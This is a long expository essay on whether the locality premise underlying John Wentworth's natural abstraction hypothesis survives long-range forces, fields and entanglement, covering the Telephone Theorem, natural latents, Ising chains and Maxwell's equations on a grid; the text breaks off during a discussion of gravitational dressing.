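# Long-range forces, fields and quantum entanglement as challenges to the locality premise in the natural abstraction argument

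## The argument from local physics to shared summaries

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture about why different minds end up with similar concepts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), has developed it since about 2020. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he claims that for most systems, the information that matters far away has many fewer dimensions than the system itself. He also claims that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same high-level concepts, largely the ones people already use. If both claims hold, people should be able to recognise the concepts inside an AI system, which would make the system easier to understand and instruct.

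The physical argument for the natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the locality premise, the assumption that each part of the world interacts directly with only a few nearby parts. Detail about a region therefore has to cross many layers before it reaches a distant observer. Noise wipes out most of it on the way, and the little that survives is the same for every distant observer.

Three facts give reason to doubt the locality premise. Gravity and electromagnetism reach across any distance, measurements on entangled particles agree in ways that no ordinary common cause explains, and some correlations fade so slowly that it is hard to say where "far away" begins. How much these facts weaken the argument depends on which of its steps need locality, and not all of them do.

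### From a causal graph to nested blankets

The account of abstraction came first. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020), Wentworth proposed that a high-level description of a thing keeps whatever is relevant far away and drops the rest. Someone who types "4+3" into a computer can ignore the exact voltages in the processor, because a few microns away nothing depends on them except through the numbers they encode. An astronomer who predicts the sun's path can treat other stars as points, since at such distances only a star's total mass and the position of its centre make a difference. (That second case is gravitational, so a force of unlimited range was among the earliest illustrations.)

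More exactly, let X be the state of a region and Y the state of everything far from it. A summary is a function f(X) that keeps what is relevant to Y:

P(Y | f(X)) = P(Y | X)

Someone who knows the summary can predict the distant variables as well as someone who knows the whole region. The summary's dimension is the number of values needed to specify it. The definition doesn't guarantee that this number is small, since f(X) = X always qualifies as a summary.

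Wentworth gives his reason for expecting small summaries in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. He pictures the low-level physics of the universe as one enormous causal graph. Each node is a variable, such as the state of a small patch of space at one moment, and arrows run from each variable to those it influences directly. Removing the arrowheads gives an interaction graph, whose edges join variables that influence each other directly.

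The locality premise restricts the graph to edges between neighbours in spacetime. In a 2022 interview on episode 15 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Wentworth based this restriction on the speed of light: "You can only directly interact with things nearby in spacetime." Any effect on something farther away has to travel through what lies between.

If learning A tells you nothing more about C once you know B, then A and C are conditionally independent given B, and B screens off A from C. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off everything inside it from everything outside it. Wentworth's example is a box that he closes and later opens. The inside can affect the outside only through the walls, or through the state of the contents when the box is closed and when it is opened, so the walls and those two states together form a blanket.

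If edges join only neighbours, blankets are easy to find, because any closed surface in spacetime will do if it is thick enough to catch every edge that crosses it. Each blanket can also be surrounded by a series of larger ones. For a warm toaster and a thermometer across the kitchen, the blankets are successive layers of air. The physical side of the argument depends on Wentworth's claim that there must be many layers between the start and the end of any long journey "because the physics of our universe is local".

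Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that nested spheres can lie close together or far apart, so counting them doesn't give a distance in metres. Wentworth agreed, and said that the point was to define what "far away" means. Filan also imagined a house with two directional antennas, one beaming out *The Simpsons* and the other the residents' heart rates. Blankets along one beam lead to a different summary from blankets along the other. Wentworth accepted this too, saying that the episode is common information within one cone of air, much as a gear's rotation speed is common information within the gear. So "the same for all observers" has to mean the same for all observers who receive the same information.

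### What a chain of noisy steps does to information

A small version of the party game illustrates the mathematics. A fair coin flip determines which of two words is the starting word, M₀. Each player in turn mishears the word with probability 0.1 and passes on what they heard, which gives the messages M₁, M₂ and so on.

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Before hearing anything, a player has one bit of uncertainty about the original word. After hearing M₁, the player has 0.47 bits, the entropy of a choice between two words with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the mutual information I(M₀; M₁) is 0.53 bits. After two steps, the chance that the word is wrong is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the mutual information is 0.32 bits. It falls to about 0.008 bits after ten steps and about 0.0001 after twenty.

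In this chain M₁ is a Markov blanket between M₀ and M₂. The second player's mishearing does not depend on the original word, so someone who knows M₁ learns nothing more about M₂ from M₀. Conditional mutual information is the mutual information that remains between two variables once a third is known, and here I(M₀; M₂ | M₁) is zero.

That zero is why the figures can only go down. One can add up what M₁ and M₂ jointly reveal about M₀ in either order:

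I(M₀; M₁) + I(M₀; M₂ | M₁) = I(M₀; M₂) + I(M₀; M₁ | M₂)

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(M₀; M₂) ≤ I(M₀; M₁). This is the data processing inequality. It holds for any chain in which each link screens off the links before it from the links after it, whether or not the chain is spatial.

Suppose every message also carries a second fair bit, such as whether it is long or short, and the players reproduce that bit without error. The total information about the original message starts at 1.53 bits, drops to 1.32 and levels off at 1. Players near the start of the line can have partial knowledge. Far down the line, in this example at least, they know the length perfectly but know nothing about the word.

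### The Telephone Theorem

The theorem generalises the example. Let M₁, M₂, … be nested Markov blankets around a region M₀, so that they form a chain. Then there are functions fₙ with two properties: fₙ(Mₙ) keeps everything in the nth blanket that bears on M₀, and its value settles down as n grows. Wentworth gave a proof sketch. The full proof is due to Jenner, Lang and Chan, in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long review of his programme, and they name the function explicitly:

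fₙ(Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ)

This is the set of probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the possible states of the region after seeing the nth blanket. It keeps everything relevant to M₀, and the harder step is to show that it settles as n increases.

The data processing inequality implies that I(M₀; Mₙ) never rises from one blanket to the next. It also cannot fall below zero, so if it starts finite, it approaches a limit. Far enough along the chain, the difference between I(M₀; Mₙ) and I(M₀; Mₙ₊ₖ) is therefore arbitrarily small for every k. By the identity above, that difference equals I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊ₖ). When it is close to zero, someone who knows the farther blanket learns almost nothing about the region from the nearer one. The nearer blanket already screens off the region from the farther one. Reasoners who see both blankets, only the nearer one, or only the farther one must therefore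 all reach nearly the same probabilities, so fₙ(Mₙ) ≈ fₙ₊ₖ(Mₙ₊ₖ).

When a step loses no information, the equality is exact. Some quantity computed from one layer then always equals a quantity computed from the next, which Wentworth calls a deterministic constraint. Message length is such a quantity in the party game. His physical example is a box of gas, with snapshots at successive times as the blankets. Collisions scramble the motions of individual molecules, but the energy, number of molecules and volume stay fixed. A physicist would use the same three quantities to describe the gas, and this match is a good part of the argument's appeal.

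The constraint need not be exact at any finite stage. Wentworth imagines cutting two pieces of string to match the length of a first, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error of standard deviation σ at every cut. No string reliably has the length of the original, but the average length changes less with each generation because more errors cancel out. The generations add variances of σ²/2, σ²/4, σ²/8 and so on to the average, which sum to σ². The average length in the millionth generation is therefore about as accurate an estimate of the first string's length as a single measurement with an error of standard deviation σ. Redundant copies can thus carry information through any number of noisy steps.

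A reader's comment under *The Telephone Theorem* called the mathematics close to a tautology, since one may keep the probabilities and discard everything else, and uncertainty cannot grow forever. That seems a fair description of the proof. The same reader noticed a more awkward mismatch between the theorem and the definition of abstraction Wentworth had given a year earlier. The theorem describes what one can learn about a fixed region from increasingly distant layers, while the definition concerns how much one must remember about a nearby region to predict distant things. The theorem alone therefore does not justify discarding detail about the nearby region.

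### How small, and how far

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* claimed that distant summaries have few dimensions. Wentworth at one point described this claim as "basically proven" by his theorems, though he added that the dimension of the summary still needed treatment. Jenner and colleagues object that the dimension was the whole claim. The party game supports their objection. If the players faithfully reproduced a million bits instead of one, the theorem would still hold, but the summary would be a million bits long. The theorem also holds for a chain that loses no information.

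Wentworth conceded the point, replying that he had been overexcited and had put the claim too strongly. His intuitions about physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as though they implied low dimension, which is arguably untrue in general. Both sides think the actual world has compact summaries, though Jenner and colleagues base this on examples and intuition. Wentworth gave AXRP a good example: six numbers fix the position of a water bottle containing something like a mole of particles, with a few more for the lid. In slides for a talk, he presents low dimension as an empirical finding, and he has also illustrated this with a linear-Gaussian toy system. Low dimension is best treated as an observation about our universe that no theorem yet explains.

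The other complaint concerns the infinite limit. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher who shares Wentworth's hopes for the programme, questioned him about the mathematics for many hours and was not satisfied. He objected that the Telephone Theorem has content only for infinitely long chains, and that its conclusion is not the limit of any useful result about finite chains. He also asked how a related theorem, which needs infinitely many variables, could explain the concept of a window when there are only finitely many windows.

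Jenner and colleagues make a similar point with a gear. Its rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise has erased that information by the time it reaches another galaxy. By the heat death of the universe, almost nothing about the gear will matter. If the theorem picks out only what survives to infinity, it leaves out most of the concepts that people use.

The party game shows how wide the gap can be. If the chance of mishearing is lowered from 0.1 to 0.001, the word still disappears completely in the limit, so the theorem's conclusion doesn't change. But 0.56 bits remain after a hundred players, and the word has almost disappeared only after a couple of thousand, so whether it belongs in the summary depends on how far down the line the observer is.

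The proof also gives a bound for finite chains. The losses along the chain cannot add up to more than the initial mutual information, so among N successive steps at least one loses at most 1/N of it. This guarantee is weak, because in the quieter version of the game every step loses very little and the word still disappears.

Wentworth again largely conceded in his reply to Soares. He agreed that finite approximations were the right aim and admitted that he had underestimated how hard they would be. His later work moved toward them, first with the Lightcone Theorem, an exact result about independence at finite separations, and then with a definition that uses neither chains nor limits.

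### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations by some hidden variable, or latent, and their latents may be quite different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. If she can, her concept can be translated into his terms.

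The answer combines two conditions. A mediator is a variable Λ that screens off the observed variables from one another:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The bias of a die mediates between its rolls, which are independent once the bias is known but correlated otherwise. The other condition is redundancy, which requires that each observed part alone determine the variable: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph to the extent that any one patch reveals it. In the approximate version, each part may leave up to ε bits of uncertainty about Λ.

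A natural latent is a mediator that can also be recovered, at least approximately, from each observed part alone. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas is enough to estimate it, and the detailed states of well-separated chunks are approximately independent given the temperature.

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. For the exact case with two observables, X₁ and X₂, let Λ be a mediator and R a redundant variable, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since both equal R, R is independent of itself given Λ. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so R is constant for each value of Λ and is therefore a function of Λ.

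If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption, so his is guaranteed to determine hers. Conversely, this guarantee requires her latent to be redundant. Bob could use X₁ itself or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially screens off X₁ from X₂. Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's in both cases, so it must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is redundancy. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other. This is the most rigorous sense so far in which different minds might be bound to share a concept, but it concerns only information. One latent may be a function of another and still be very hard to compute from it.

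The theorem allows for error at finite sizes, which partly answers Soares's complaint. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. The median of the first batch is almost redundant because knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

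The paper does not guarantee that natural latents exist, and often they do not. In the party game with one noisy word, M₀ and M₂ are correlated, but no non-trivial function of one always equals a function of the other. A redundant latent would therefore have to be constant, and a constant cannot account for the correlation. If the messages also have a length that is copied faithfully, that length is exactly redundant between any two messages, and it mediates better between messages that are further apart. Between M₀ and M₁ it falls short as a mediator by 0.53 bits, which is the information about the word that it leaves out. Between M₀ and M₂₀ it falls short by only 0.0001 bits, so it is a natural latent for all practical purposes.

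Wentworth and Lorell remark that one usually pictures X₁ and X₂ as apart in space or time, but that "the math will not require that assumption". The rolls of a die, for example, have a natural latent even though their spatial arrangement is irrelevant. Locality's role is to give a reason to expect natural latents between distant parts of the physical world, because it puts many lossy layers between them. It may also help justify the theorems' assumption that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂. Wentworth has argued that the local structure of spacetime strongly favours some divisions over others.

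### The steps that use locality

Locality matters most early in the argument, where it supplies the nested blankets. If every variable influenced every other directly, the only blanket around a variable would be the rest of the world, and there would be no second layer. But locality alone does not make detail disappear. If each cell in a row copies its left-hand neighbour's bit at every tick of a clock, each cell is influenced only by its neighbour, yet every bit travels down the row undamaged. For detail to disappear, the world must also be noisy or chaotic, and Jenner and colleagues explicitly list noise and chaos alongside locality.

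The last step, from a small summary to shared concepts, also requires a premise about minds. Wentworth told AXRP in 2022 that his mathematics did not yet cover which agents would use these abstractions, though he expected anything that tries to influence distant things to care about the information that reaches those things.

| Step in the argument | Support | Use of locality |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence joins only neighbours in spacetime | Physics, chiefly the light-speed limit | This is the locality premise |
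| Many nested Markov blankets surround any region | The shape of the interaction graph | Essential |
| Information about the region never rises from one blanket to the next | Data processing inequality | None |
| What the blankets reveal about the region settles to a limit | Telephone Theorem | None in the proof, which takes the chain of blankets as given |
| Most detail disappears on the way | Noise and chaos | Partial: it supplies the layers but not the loss |
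| The surviving summary has few dimensions | Observation | None established |
| Different minds share the summary | Natural latent theorems, plus a premise about what minds need to predict | None in the proofs; a reason to expect natural latents and an agreed division of the world |

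## Five meanings of locality and how they differ

The statement that the world is local can mean five different things:

1. Direct interactions join only near neighbours. This is the locality premise.
2. Influence spreads at a finite speed.
3. A region that separates two others screens them off from each other.
4. Correlations fade with distance.
5. What one region reveals about distant ones fits in a low-dimensional summary.

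The natural abstraction argument starts from the first claim and is meant to arrive at the fifth, which Wentworth calls "abstractability". In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he supports the fifth claim with the example of a sled. An experimenter can make the sled's speed consistent by controlling about a dozen variables out of billions. This is evidence that small summaries exist, but not that they come from local interactions.

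Even the first two claims can each hold without the other, although Wentworth bases one on the other. In the textbook equation for heat flow, each point of a metal rod exchanges heat only with the points right beside it, yet warming one end immediately raises the temperature at the other end by a tiny amount. So interactions can be local without any speed limit. Conversely, a force that jumped from one star to another without passing through the space between, but arrived years late, would obey a speed limit and still violate the locality premise.

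### From local energies to screening off

The link between the locality premise and screening off is tightest for systems in thermal equilibrium. The Gibbs distribution gives the probability of each state x of such a system:

P(x) = e^(−E(x)/kT) / Z

Here E(x) is the energy of the state, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Lower-energy states are more probable, and this effect is stronger when the system is colder. The textbook chapter *Gibbs states* motivates the formula by showing that this distribution has the greatest entropy of any with the same average energy.

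The locality premise is a restriction on the energy, which is a sum of terms. Each term may involve only variables from a single clique, a set of variables that are all neighbours of one another in the interaction graph. In a simple chain, the largest cliques are pairs of adjacent variables.

Now suppose that region B separates region A from region C, so that no edge joins A directly to C. No energy term can then contain variables from both A and C. The energy splits into two parts, E₁(A, B) + E₂(B, C), and the probability splits into two factors:

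P(A, B, C) = (1/Z) · e^(−E₁(A,B)/kT) · e^(−E₂(B,C)/kT)

For any fixed state of B, the first factor depends only on A and the second only on C, so B screens off A from C.

The Hammersley–Clifford theorem adds the converse. If every state has a positive probability, and the neighbours of each region screen it off from everything else, then the distribution must be a Gibbs distribution whose energy is a sum over cliques. Clifford, in *Markov Random Fields in Statistics*, recalls that he and John Hammersley proved this for arbitrary graphs at Berkeley in 1971 and never published the paper. The proof in *Gibbs states* is simpler and builds the energy terms directly out of the probabilities. For two variables u and v that can each be 0 or 1, the interaction term is −kT times

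log [ P(1,1) · P(0,0) / (P(1,0) · P(0,1)) ]

with every other variable held at 0. If u and v are not neighbours, screening off makes them independent given the rest. The ratio is then 1, its logarithm is 0, and the interaction vanishes. So for classical equilibrium systems with positive probabilities, the locality premise and screening off amount to the same thing.

The positivity condition cannot be dropped. According to the obituary *John Michael Hammersley (1920-2004)*, Hammersley promised the students of a graduate course a solution that did without it, but one of them, John Moussouris, found a counterexample. It uses four variables in a ring, which can be pictured as lamps at the corners of a square. Switching the lamps on one at a time, going round the square, and then off in the same order produces eight patterns. Each of these has equal probability, and the other eight have probability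 zero. Any two opposite lamps screen off the other two from each other. But two adjacent lamps can show any of the four combinations of on and off, so if the distribution were a product of factors for adjacent pairs, all those factors would be positive and all sixteen patterns would be possible. The counterexample limits only the converse, since local energies still guarantee screening off. A system with finite energies also meets the positivity condition at any temperature above zero, because every state then has a positive probability.

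Whether the system is in equilibrium matters more. When a small hump in the middle of a long taut string is released, it splits into two smaller humps that travel in opposite directions and leave the string between them flat. Each point pulls only on its neighbours, yet you can infer the height of the right hump from the height of the left one, and you can't infer either from the flat stretch between them. A snapshot of the middle therefore doesn't screen off the two sides from each other, and you also need to know what the middle was doing earlier. Wentworth's Markov blankets avoid this problem because they are surfaces in spacetime, so they can include the earlier motion.

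### A chain of spins

The Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet, is a good place to see several of the claims at work. In one dimension it is a row of spins, each pointing up (s = +1) or down (s = −1), with energy

E = −J · (s₀s₁ + s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + …)

Each adjacent pair of spins adds −J to the energy if the two point the same way and +J if they don't. When J is positive, neighbouring spins tend to align, and J/kT measures the strength of that tendency relative to the disordering effect of heat.

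The correlations take only a few lines to work out. Let b₁ = s₀s₁, b₂ = s₁s₂ and so on, so that each b is +1 for an agreeing pair and −1 for a disagreeing one. The energy is then −J times the sum of the b's. It has no terms that combine two of them, so the b's are independent. Each is +1 with probability e^(J/kT) / (e^(J/kT) + e^(−J/kT)), which makes its average tanh(J/kT). The product of the first r of them is s₀sᵣ, because every spin in between appears twice and squares to one. The average of a product of independent variables is the product of their averages, so

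average of s₀sᵣ = tanh(J/kT)^r

Since up and down are equally likely, this average is the correlation between spins r steps apart. It decays exponentially with r. The correlation length, the distance over which it falls by a factor of e, is −1/ln tanh(J/kT) here.

At J/kT = 1, adjacent spins disagree with probability 0.12 and the correlation length is about 3.7 steps. Spins ten steps apart have a correlation of about 0.066 and only 0.003 bits of mutual information. The party game with one noisy word is the same chain at a slightly lower temperature, with J/kT about 1.1.

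Screening off holds exactly at every temperature. Given any one spin, the spins to its left depend only on the b's to its left, and the spins to its right only on the b's to its right. *Higher-order interactions in statistical physics and machine learning* (2020) checks directly that screening off also holds in two dimensions, on a square grid where each spin has four neighbours. The ratio of a spin's probabilities of pointing up and down depends only on those neighbours, because every energy term that leaves out the spin cancels. For example, if J/kT is 0.5 and three of the neighbours point up and one down, the spin points up with probability 0.88, whatever the state of the rest of the grid.

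How quickly correlations fade with distance, however, depends on temperature. As the chain cools, tanh(J/kT) approaches 1 and the correlation length grows without limit. At J/kT = 5 it is about 11,000 steps, so the two ends of a chain of 1,000 spins still have a correlation of 0.91. In the limit of zero temperature, all the spins agree and the correlation is 1 at any distance.

So correlations can stop fading while screening off remains perfect. The distinction is general. As Yang (2026) notes in *Improved estimate of local Markovianity for quantum Gibbs states*, a classical Gibbs distribution keeps its screening property even at a phase transition, such as the critical point of the two-dimensional Ising model, where correlations become long-ranged. (In quantum systems screening off is generally only approximate.)

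The cold chain also has a one-bit summary, which records whether the spins point up or down and is enough to predict every distant spin almost perfectly. In the limit, this bit is a natural latent, because any single spin reveals it and the spins are independent given its value.

In the warmer chain, too, the last spin of any stretch is a one-bit summary of that stretch. Once that spin is known, the rest of the stretch doesn't help to predict anything beyond it. But at J/kT = 1, the last spin barely helps to predict a spin ten steps away.

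Faster decay therefore doesn't always help the argument. Detail has to fade, but if every correlation faded, distant observers would have nothing in common to form concepts about.

### Why the first four claims do not guarantee small summaries

A game of telephone in which players faithfully copy a million-bit message satisfies the first three claims and fails the fifth. Each player hears only the previous player, the message moves one place per turn, and each copy screens off the earlier copies from the later ones. The game fails the fifth claim because the summary is still a million bits long. A good fibre-optic cable comes close to this in practice.

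Screening off does limit the size of the summary. If only neighbours interact, the outer layer of a block screens off its interior from the outside, so the state of that layer is always a sufficient summary. For a cube with 10⁸ atoms along each edge, this means describing about 6 × 10¹⁶ atoms instead of about 10²⁴. That still takes far more than the handful of numbers that fix the position of a water bottle.

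The error-free message violates the fourth claim, since its correlations never fade. But fading correlations don't guarantee a small summary. For example, a region could consist of the first spin in each of a million separate, parallel Ising chains, all at J/kT = 1. The spin ten steps along each chain carries only about 0.0031 bits about that chain's first spin, but together these spins carry about 3,100 bits about the region. This information is spread evenly across the chains, so a summary that ignored half of them would lose half of it.

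Distance does eventually help, because after fifty steps the million chains together carry about a millionth of a bit, and an observer who tolerates tiny errors needs no summary. Between those two distances, the summary shrinks from unmanageably large to empty without becoming a compact and useful concept.

Correlations between individual variables can also miss information altogether. Let a, b and c be independent fair bits in one place, and let three distant bits record whether a + b, b + c and a + b + c are odd. Any two of these six bits are independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet the three distant bits together determine a, b and c, because comparing the first with the third gives c, the second then gives b, and the first gives a. A million such triples would need a summary of three million bits. Mutual information between whole regions would detect this dependence, so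 it is a safer measure of fading than pairwise correlation.

The steps of the abstraction argument therefore need different claims:

| Claim | Steps that need it |
|---|---|
| 1. Direct interactions join only near neighbours | The existence of many nested Markov blankets around a region |
| 2. Influence spreads at a finite speed | None directly, though Wentworth uses it to justify the first claim |
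| 3. A separating region screens off its two sides | The data processing inequality and the Telephone Theorem, which both require each blanket to screen off the earlier ones from the later ones |
| 4. Correlations fade with distance | The loss of detail on the way, though the claim must fail for whatever the summary preserves |
| 5. A low-dimensional summary is enough | The claim that few dimensions survive, and the step to shared concepts for minds with limited memory |

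## How fields turn forces at a distance into local interactions

Electric and gravitational forces look nothing like the neighbour-to-neighbour couplings of the Ising chain. By Coulomb's law, N charges q₁, q₂, … at rest have the potential energy

U = sum over all pairs of qᵢqⱼ / (4πε₀rᵢⱼ)

where rᵢⱼ is the distance between two charges and ε₀ is a constant. Newton's law of gravity gives the same form, with masses in place of charges and the opposite sign. Every pair contributes a term, however far apart the two particles are, so the interaction graph has N(N−1)/2 edges, or 499,500 for a thousand particles. The only Markov blanket of particles around any one of them is therefore all the rest.

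Newton disliked that his law of gravity involved action at a distance. Galchen and Albert recount in *Nonlocality from Newton to Maxwell* that he tried repeatedly to find a local mechanism, including one in which tiny jiggling particles fill empty space. He came to think that his law described gravity without explaining what underlies it. Nineteenth-century physicists found a local account of electricity by adding variables, in the form of a field value at every point of space. At first they treated these values merely as bookkeeping.

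### A row of charges

A one-dimensional example shows how the extra variables help. Each cell in a row has a charge of +1, 0 or −1, and the charges add up to zero. In suitable units, each pair of charges has energy −½qᵢqⱼ times the distance between them, so the force between two charges doesn't weaken with distance. (Large parallel charged sheets behave this way.) The row +1, 0, −1, +1, −1 has four nonzero charges, which form six pairs with a total energy of 1.5.

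We can now give each link between adjacent cells a field value equal to the total charge to its left. The four values are 1, 1, 0 and 1. If each link has an energy equal to half the square of its field, the energies again sum to 1.5, and the two sums agree for every neutral row. But each energy term now involves only one link. The rule for the field is also local, since the field to the right of a cell equals the field to its left plus the charge in the cell.

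In thermal equilibrium, the Gibbs distribution therefore splits into local factors, and the field on any link screens off everything to its left from everything to its right. This holds even though combinations that break the rule have probability zero. The charges alone don't screen off the two sides. If you know only that the middle cell contains −1, the charges on its two sides must add up to +1, so learning the total on one side gives you the total on the other. The field on a link screens off the two sides because its value gives the total charge on each.

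### Maxwell's equations on a grid

Moving charges also produce magnetic fields. Two of Maxwell's equations describe how the electric field E and the magnetic field B change:

∂B/∂t = −∇ × E

∂E/∂t = c² ∇ × B − J/ε₀

Here J is the electric current per unit area, c is the speed of light, and the curl, ∇ ×, measures how strongly a field circulates around a point.

To see which variables influence which, picture space as scaffolding made of rods of length a, and let time advance in ticks of length Δt. Each rod has one number, the electric field along it. Each square opening between four rods also has one number, the magnetic field through it. The first equation becomes

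new B = old B − (Δt/a) · (E₁ + E₂ − E₃ − E₄)

where the four E values belong to the rods around the opening. The second becomes

new E = old E + (c²Δt/a) · (B₁ + B₂ − B₃ − B₄) − (Δt/ε₀) · J

where the four B values belong to the openings that meet at the rod, and J is the current along it. A charge q with velocity v feels the force q(E + v × B), which depends only on the fields where the charge is. It acts back on the field only through the current on the rods it moves along.

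Two distant charges no longer share an edge in the interaction graph. If you shake one, the electric field changes on the rods beside it, then the magnetic field changes in the openings around those rods, then the electric field changes on the next rods out. In the limit of a very fine grid, this disturbance travels at speed c. According to Galchen and Albert, physicists learned what light was because this speed matched the measured speed of light.

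Using fields to make interactions local requires many more variables. A thousand particles, each with three position coordinates and three velocity components, take 6,000 numbers to describe. A scaffold with 100 cubes along each side adds about six million field values, and halving the rod length multiplies that by eight. In the continuum, the number of field values is infinite.

Fields also make blankets larger. Moving a magnet inside a closed cardboard box can swing a compass needle outside it, though no matter crosses the walls. A blanket around the box must therefore include the field at the walls at every moment, as well as any matter that crosses them. For the scaffold just described, the outermost layer of cubes has roughly 350,000 field values per tick. Still, fields restore the nested blankets that the abstraction argument needs.

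### Gauss's law as a constraint

Gauss's law, another of Maxwell's equations, contains no time derivative:

∇ · E = ρ/ε₀

Here ρ is the charge per unit volume, and the divergence, ∇ ·, measures how much field flows out of a point. The law is a constraint on which combinations of field and charge can exist at a single moment, and it doesn't predict how they change. On the scaffold, it requires the electric fields on the six rods at each joint, counted as positive when they point outward, to add up to q/(ε₀a²), where q is the charge at that joint.

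If the constraint holds at one tick, the equations of motion preserve it. For each opening that touches a joint, two of the opening's rods meet there. The opening's magnetic field raises the outward electric field on one rod by exactly as much as it lowers the field on the other, so the total outward field at the joint stays the same. When a charge q leaves the joint along a rod, the current term lowers the outward field on that rod by q/(ε₀a²), which matches the joint's loss of charge.

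Now add up the constraint over all the joints in a region. Each interior rod counts twice with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves only the rods that stick out through the surface. In the continuum this gives

flux of E through a closed surface = (charge inside)/ε₀

The field on the surface determines the charge inside at every moment, without delay. This doesn't violate the speed-of-light limit, because the charge inside can change only if charge crosses the surface.

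Information about the total charge in a region is thus preserved at any distance. The electric flux is the same through all nested surfaces with no charge between them. In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), Wentworth restates his earlier Telephone Theorem as the claim that conserved quantities mediate long-range interactions, and electric flux is an especially clear example. The total flux gives only the total charge, but the pattern of the field over the surface can reveal more.

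The one-dimensional result about equilibrium carries over to three dimensions. The electric field has energy ½ε₀E² per unit volume, so its total energy is a sum of local terms, and Gauss's law is a local restriction at each point. For given charges, every permitted field is the Coulomb field plus a remainder with zero divergence, and the energies of the two parts add. Summing over all possible remainders therefore contributes the same factor to the probability of every arrangement of charges, which leaves the Gibbs distribution for Coulomb's law. The all-to-all graph and the local one describe the same charges, but the local one also includes the field.

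### Taking the field out again

Physicists can also eliminate the field and return to forces at a distance. Maxwell's equations give the field at any point as a sum of contributions from all the charges, each delayed by the time light takes to arrive, plus any free radiation. If one assumes that there is no free radiation and substitutes this sum into the force law, the law no longer contains the field, and each charge responds directly to the earlier motion of every other charge. Walther Ritz proposed a theory of this kind in 1908.

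John Wheeler and Richard Feynman took a time-symmetric version much further in the 1940s. In their theory, half of the force on a charge comes from the past positions of the other charges and half from their future positions. An electron on Earth interacts directly with an electron in the sun as it was eight minutes ago and as it will be eight minutes from now. The theory appealed to them partly because it has no field and charges act only on one another, which avoids the problem that a point charge's own field is infinite at its own position. *Remarks on the Origin of Path Integration* (2008) explains that they also had to suppose that an accelerated electron alone in the universe would not radiate.

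Real electrons do radiate, and nobody sees effects arrive before their causes. Wheeler and Feynman explained both facts by supposing that surrounding matter eventually absorbs everything a charge emits. Let "ret" stand for the ordinary delayed field of a charge and "adv" for its time-reversed counterpart. Near the charge, the combined response of the absorbing matter is ½(ret − adv), so the total is

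½(ret + adv) + ½(ret − adv) = ret

The second term also accounts for the drag that a radiating charge feels. According to *Against Fields* (2018), which defends the theory, this drag doesn't depend on the masses, charges or exact arrangement of the absorbing particles.

The resulting graph is as far from local as possible, and it also complicates prediction. *Response Theory of the Electron-Phonon Coupling* (2016) shows that the Wheeler–Feynman equations correspond to what remains of field theory after eliminating the field, and that they don't allow an initial value problem. This means that the current positions and velocities of all the particles are not enough to predict what happens next. Including the field in the present state makes that state screen off the past from the future, because light on its way from the sun otherwise exists only as a relation between past and future events.

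Energy conservation raises a similar difficulty. Galchen and Albert report that isolated groups of charged particles often seemed to gain or lose energy, until Maxwell accounted for the difference by assigning energy to the field. *Absorbing the Arrow of Electromagnetic Radiation* (2022) argues that Wheeler–Feynman theory gives up conservation, at least if energy is a property of the world at a moment. But *Against Fields* argues that a generalised conservation law still holds. The theory had worse prospects in quantum physics. According to *Mach's principle, Action at a Distance and Cosmology* (2014), Wheeler and Feynman abandoned it because electrons do interact with themselves.

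For classical charges in a suitably absorbing universe, though, both theories predict the same phenomena, even though only one has a local graph. The locality premise therefore concerns the world as described by fields, and other changes of variables can also affect whether it holds.

### Why gravity is harder

Newtonian gravity also has a field, the potential φ, which obeys ∇²φ = 4πGρ. Here ρ is now the mass per unit volume and G is Newton's constant. This equation relates φ at each point only to its immediate surroundings, but it has no time derivative, so the whole law is a constraint. If a mass moves, φ changes everywhere at once.

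Einstein's general relativity supplies the missing dynamics. Its ten field equations relate the curvature of spacetime at each point to the energy and momentum at the same point. Six of them govern change, and the other four are constraints, which Donnelly and Giddings (2017), in *How is quantum information localized in gravity?*, treat as the gravitational version of Gauss's law. For weak gravity, the constraint on energy is

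∂ᵢ∂ⱼhᵢⱼ − ∂ᵢ∂ᵢhⱼⱼ = (κ/2) T₀₀

Here h is the departure of spatial geometry from flatness, T₀₀ is the energy density, κ is √(32πG), and repeated indices are summed over the three directions of space. As with charge, the field on a distant surface determines the total energy inside it.

Local observables are hard to define in general relativity because coordinates are arbitrary labels that can be changed without changing the physics. "The field at point x" therefore doesn't refer to anything measurable until something physical picks out the point. One solution is to locate the point relative to matter, such as the observer's apparatus. Another is to locate it using the gravitational field alone, which Giddings (2025) considers more minimal in *Gravitational dressing*. With this second method, an operator that creates a particle must also create the particle's gravitational field, and this addition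 to the operator is called its gravitational dressing.

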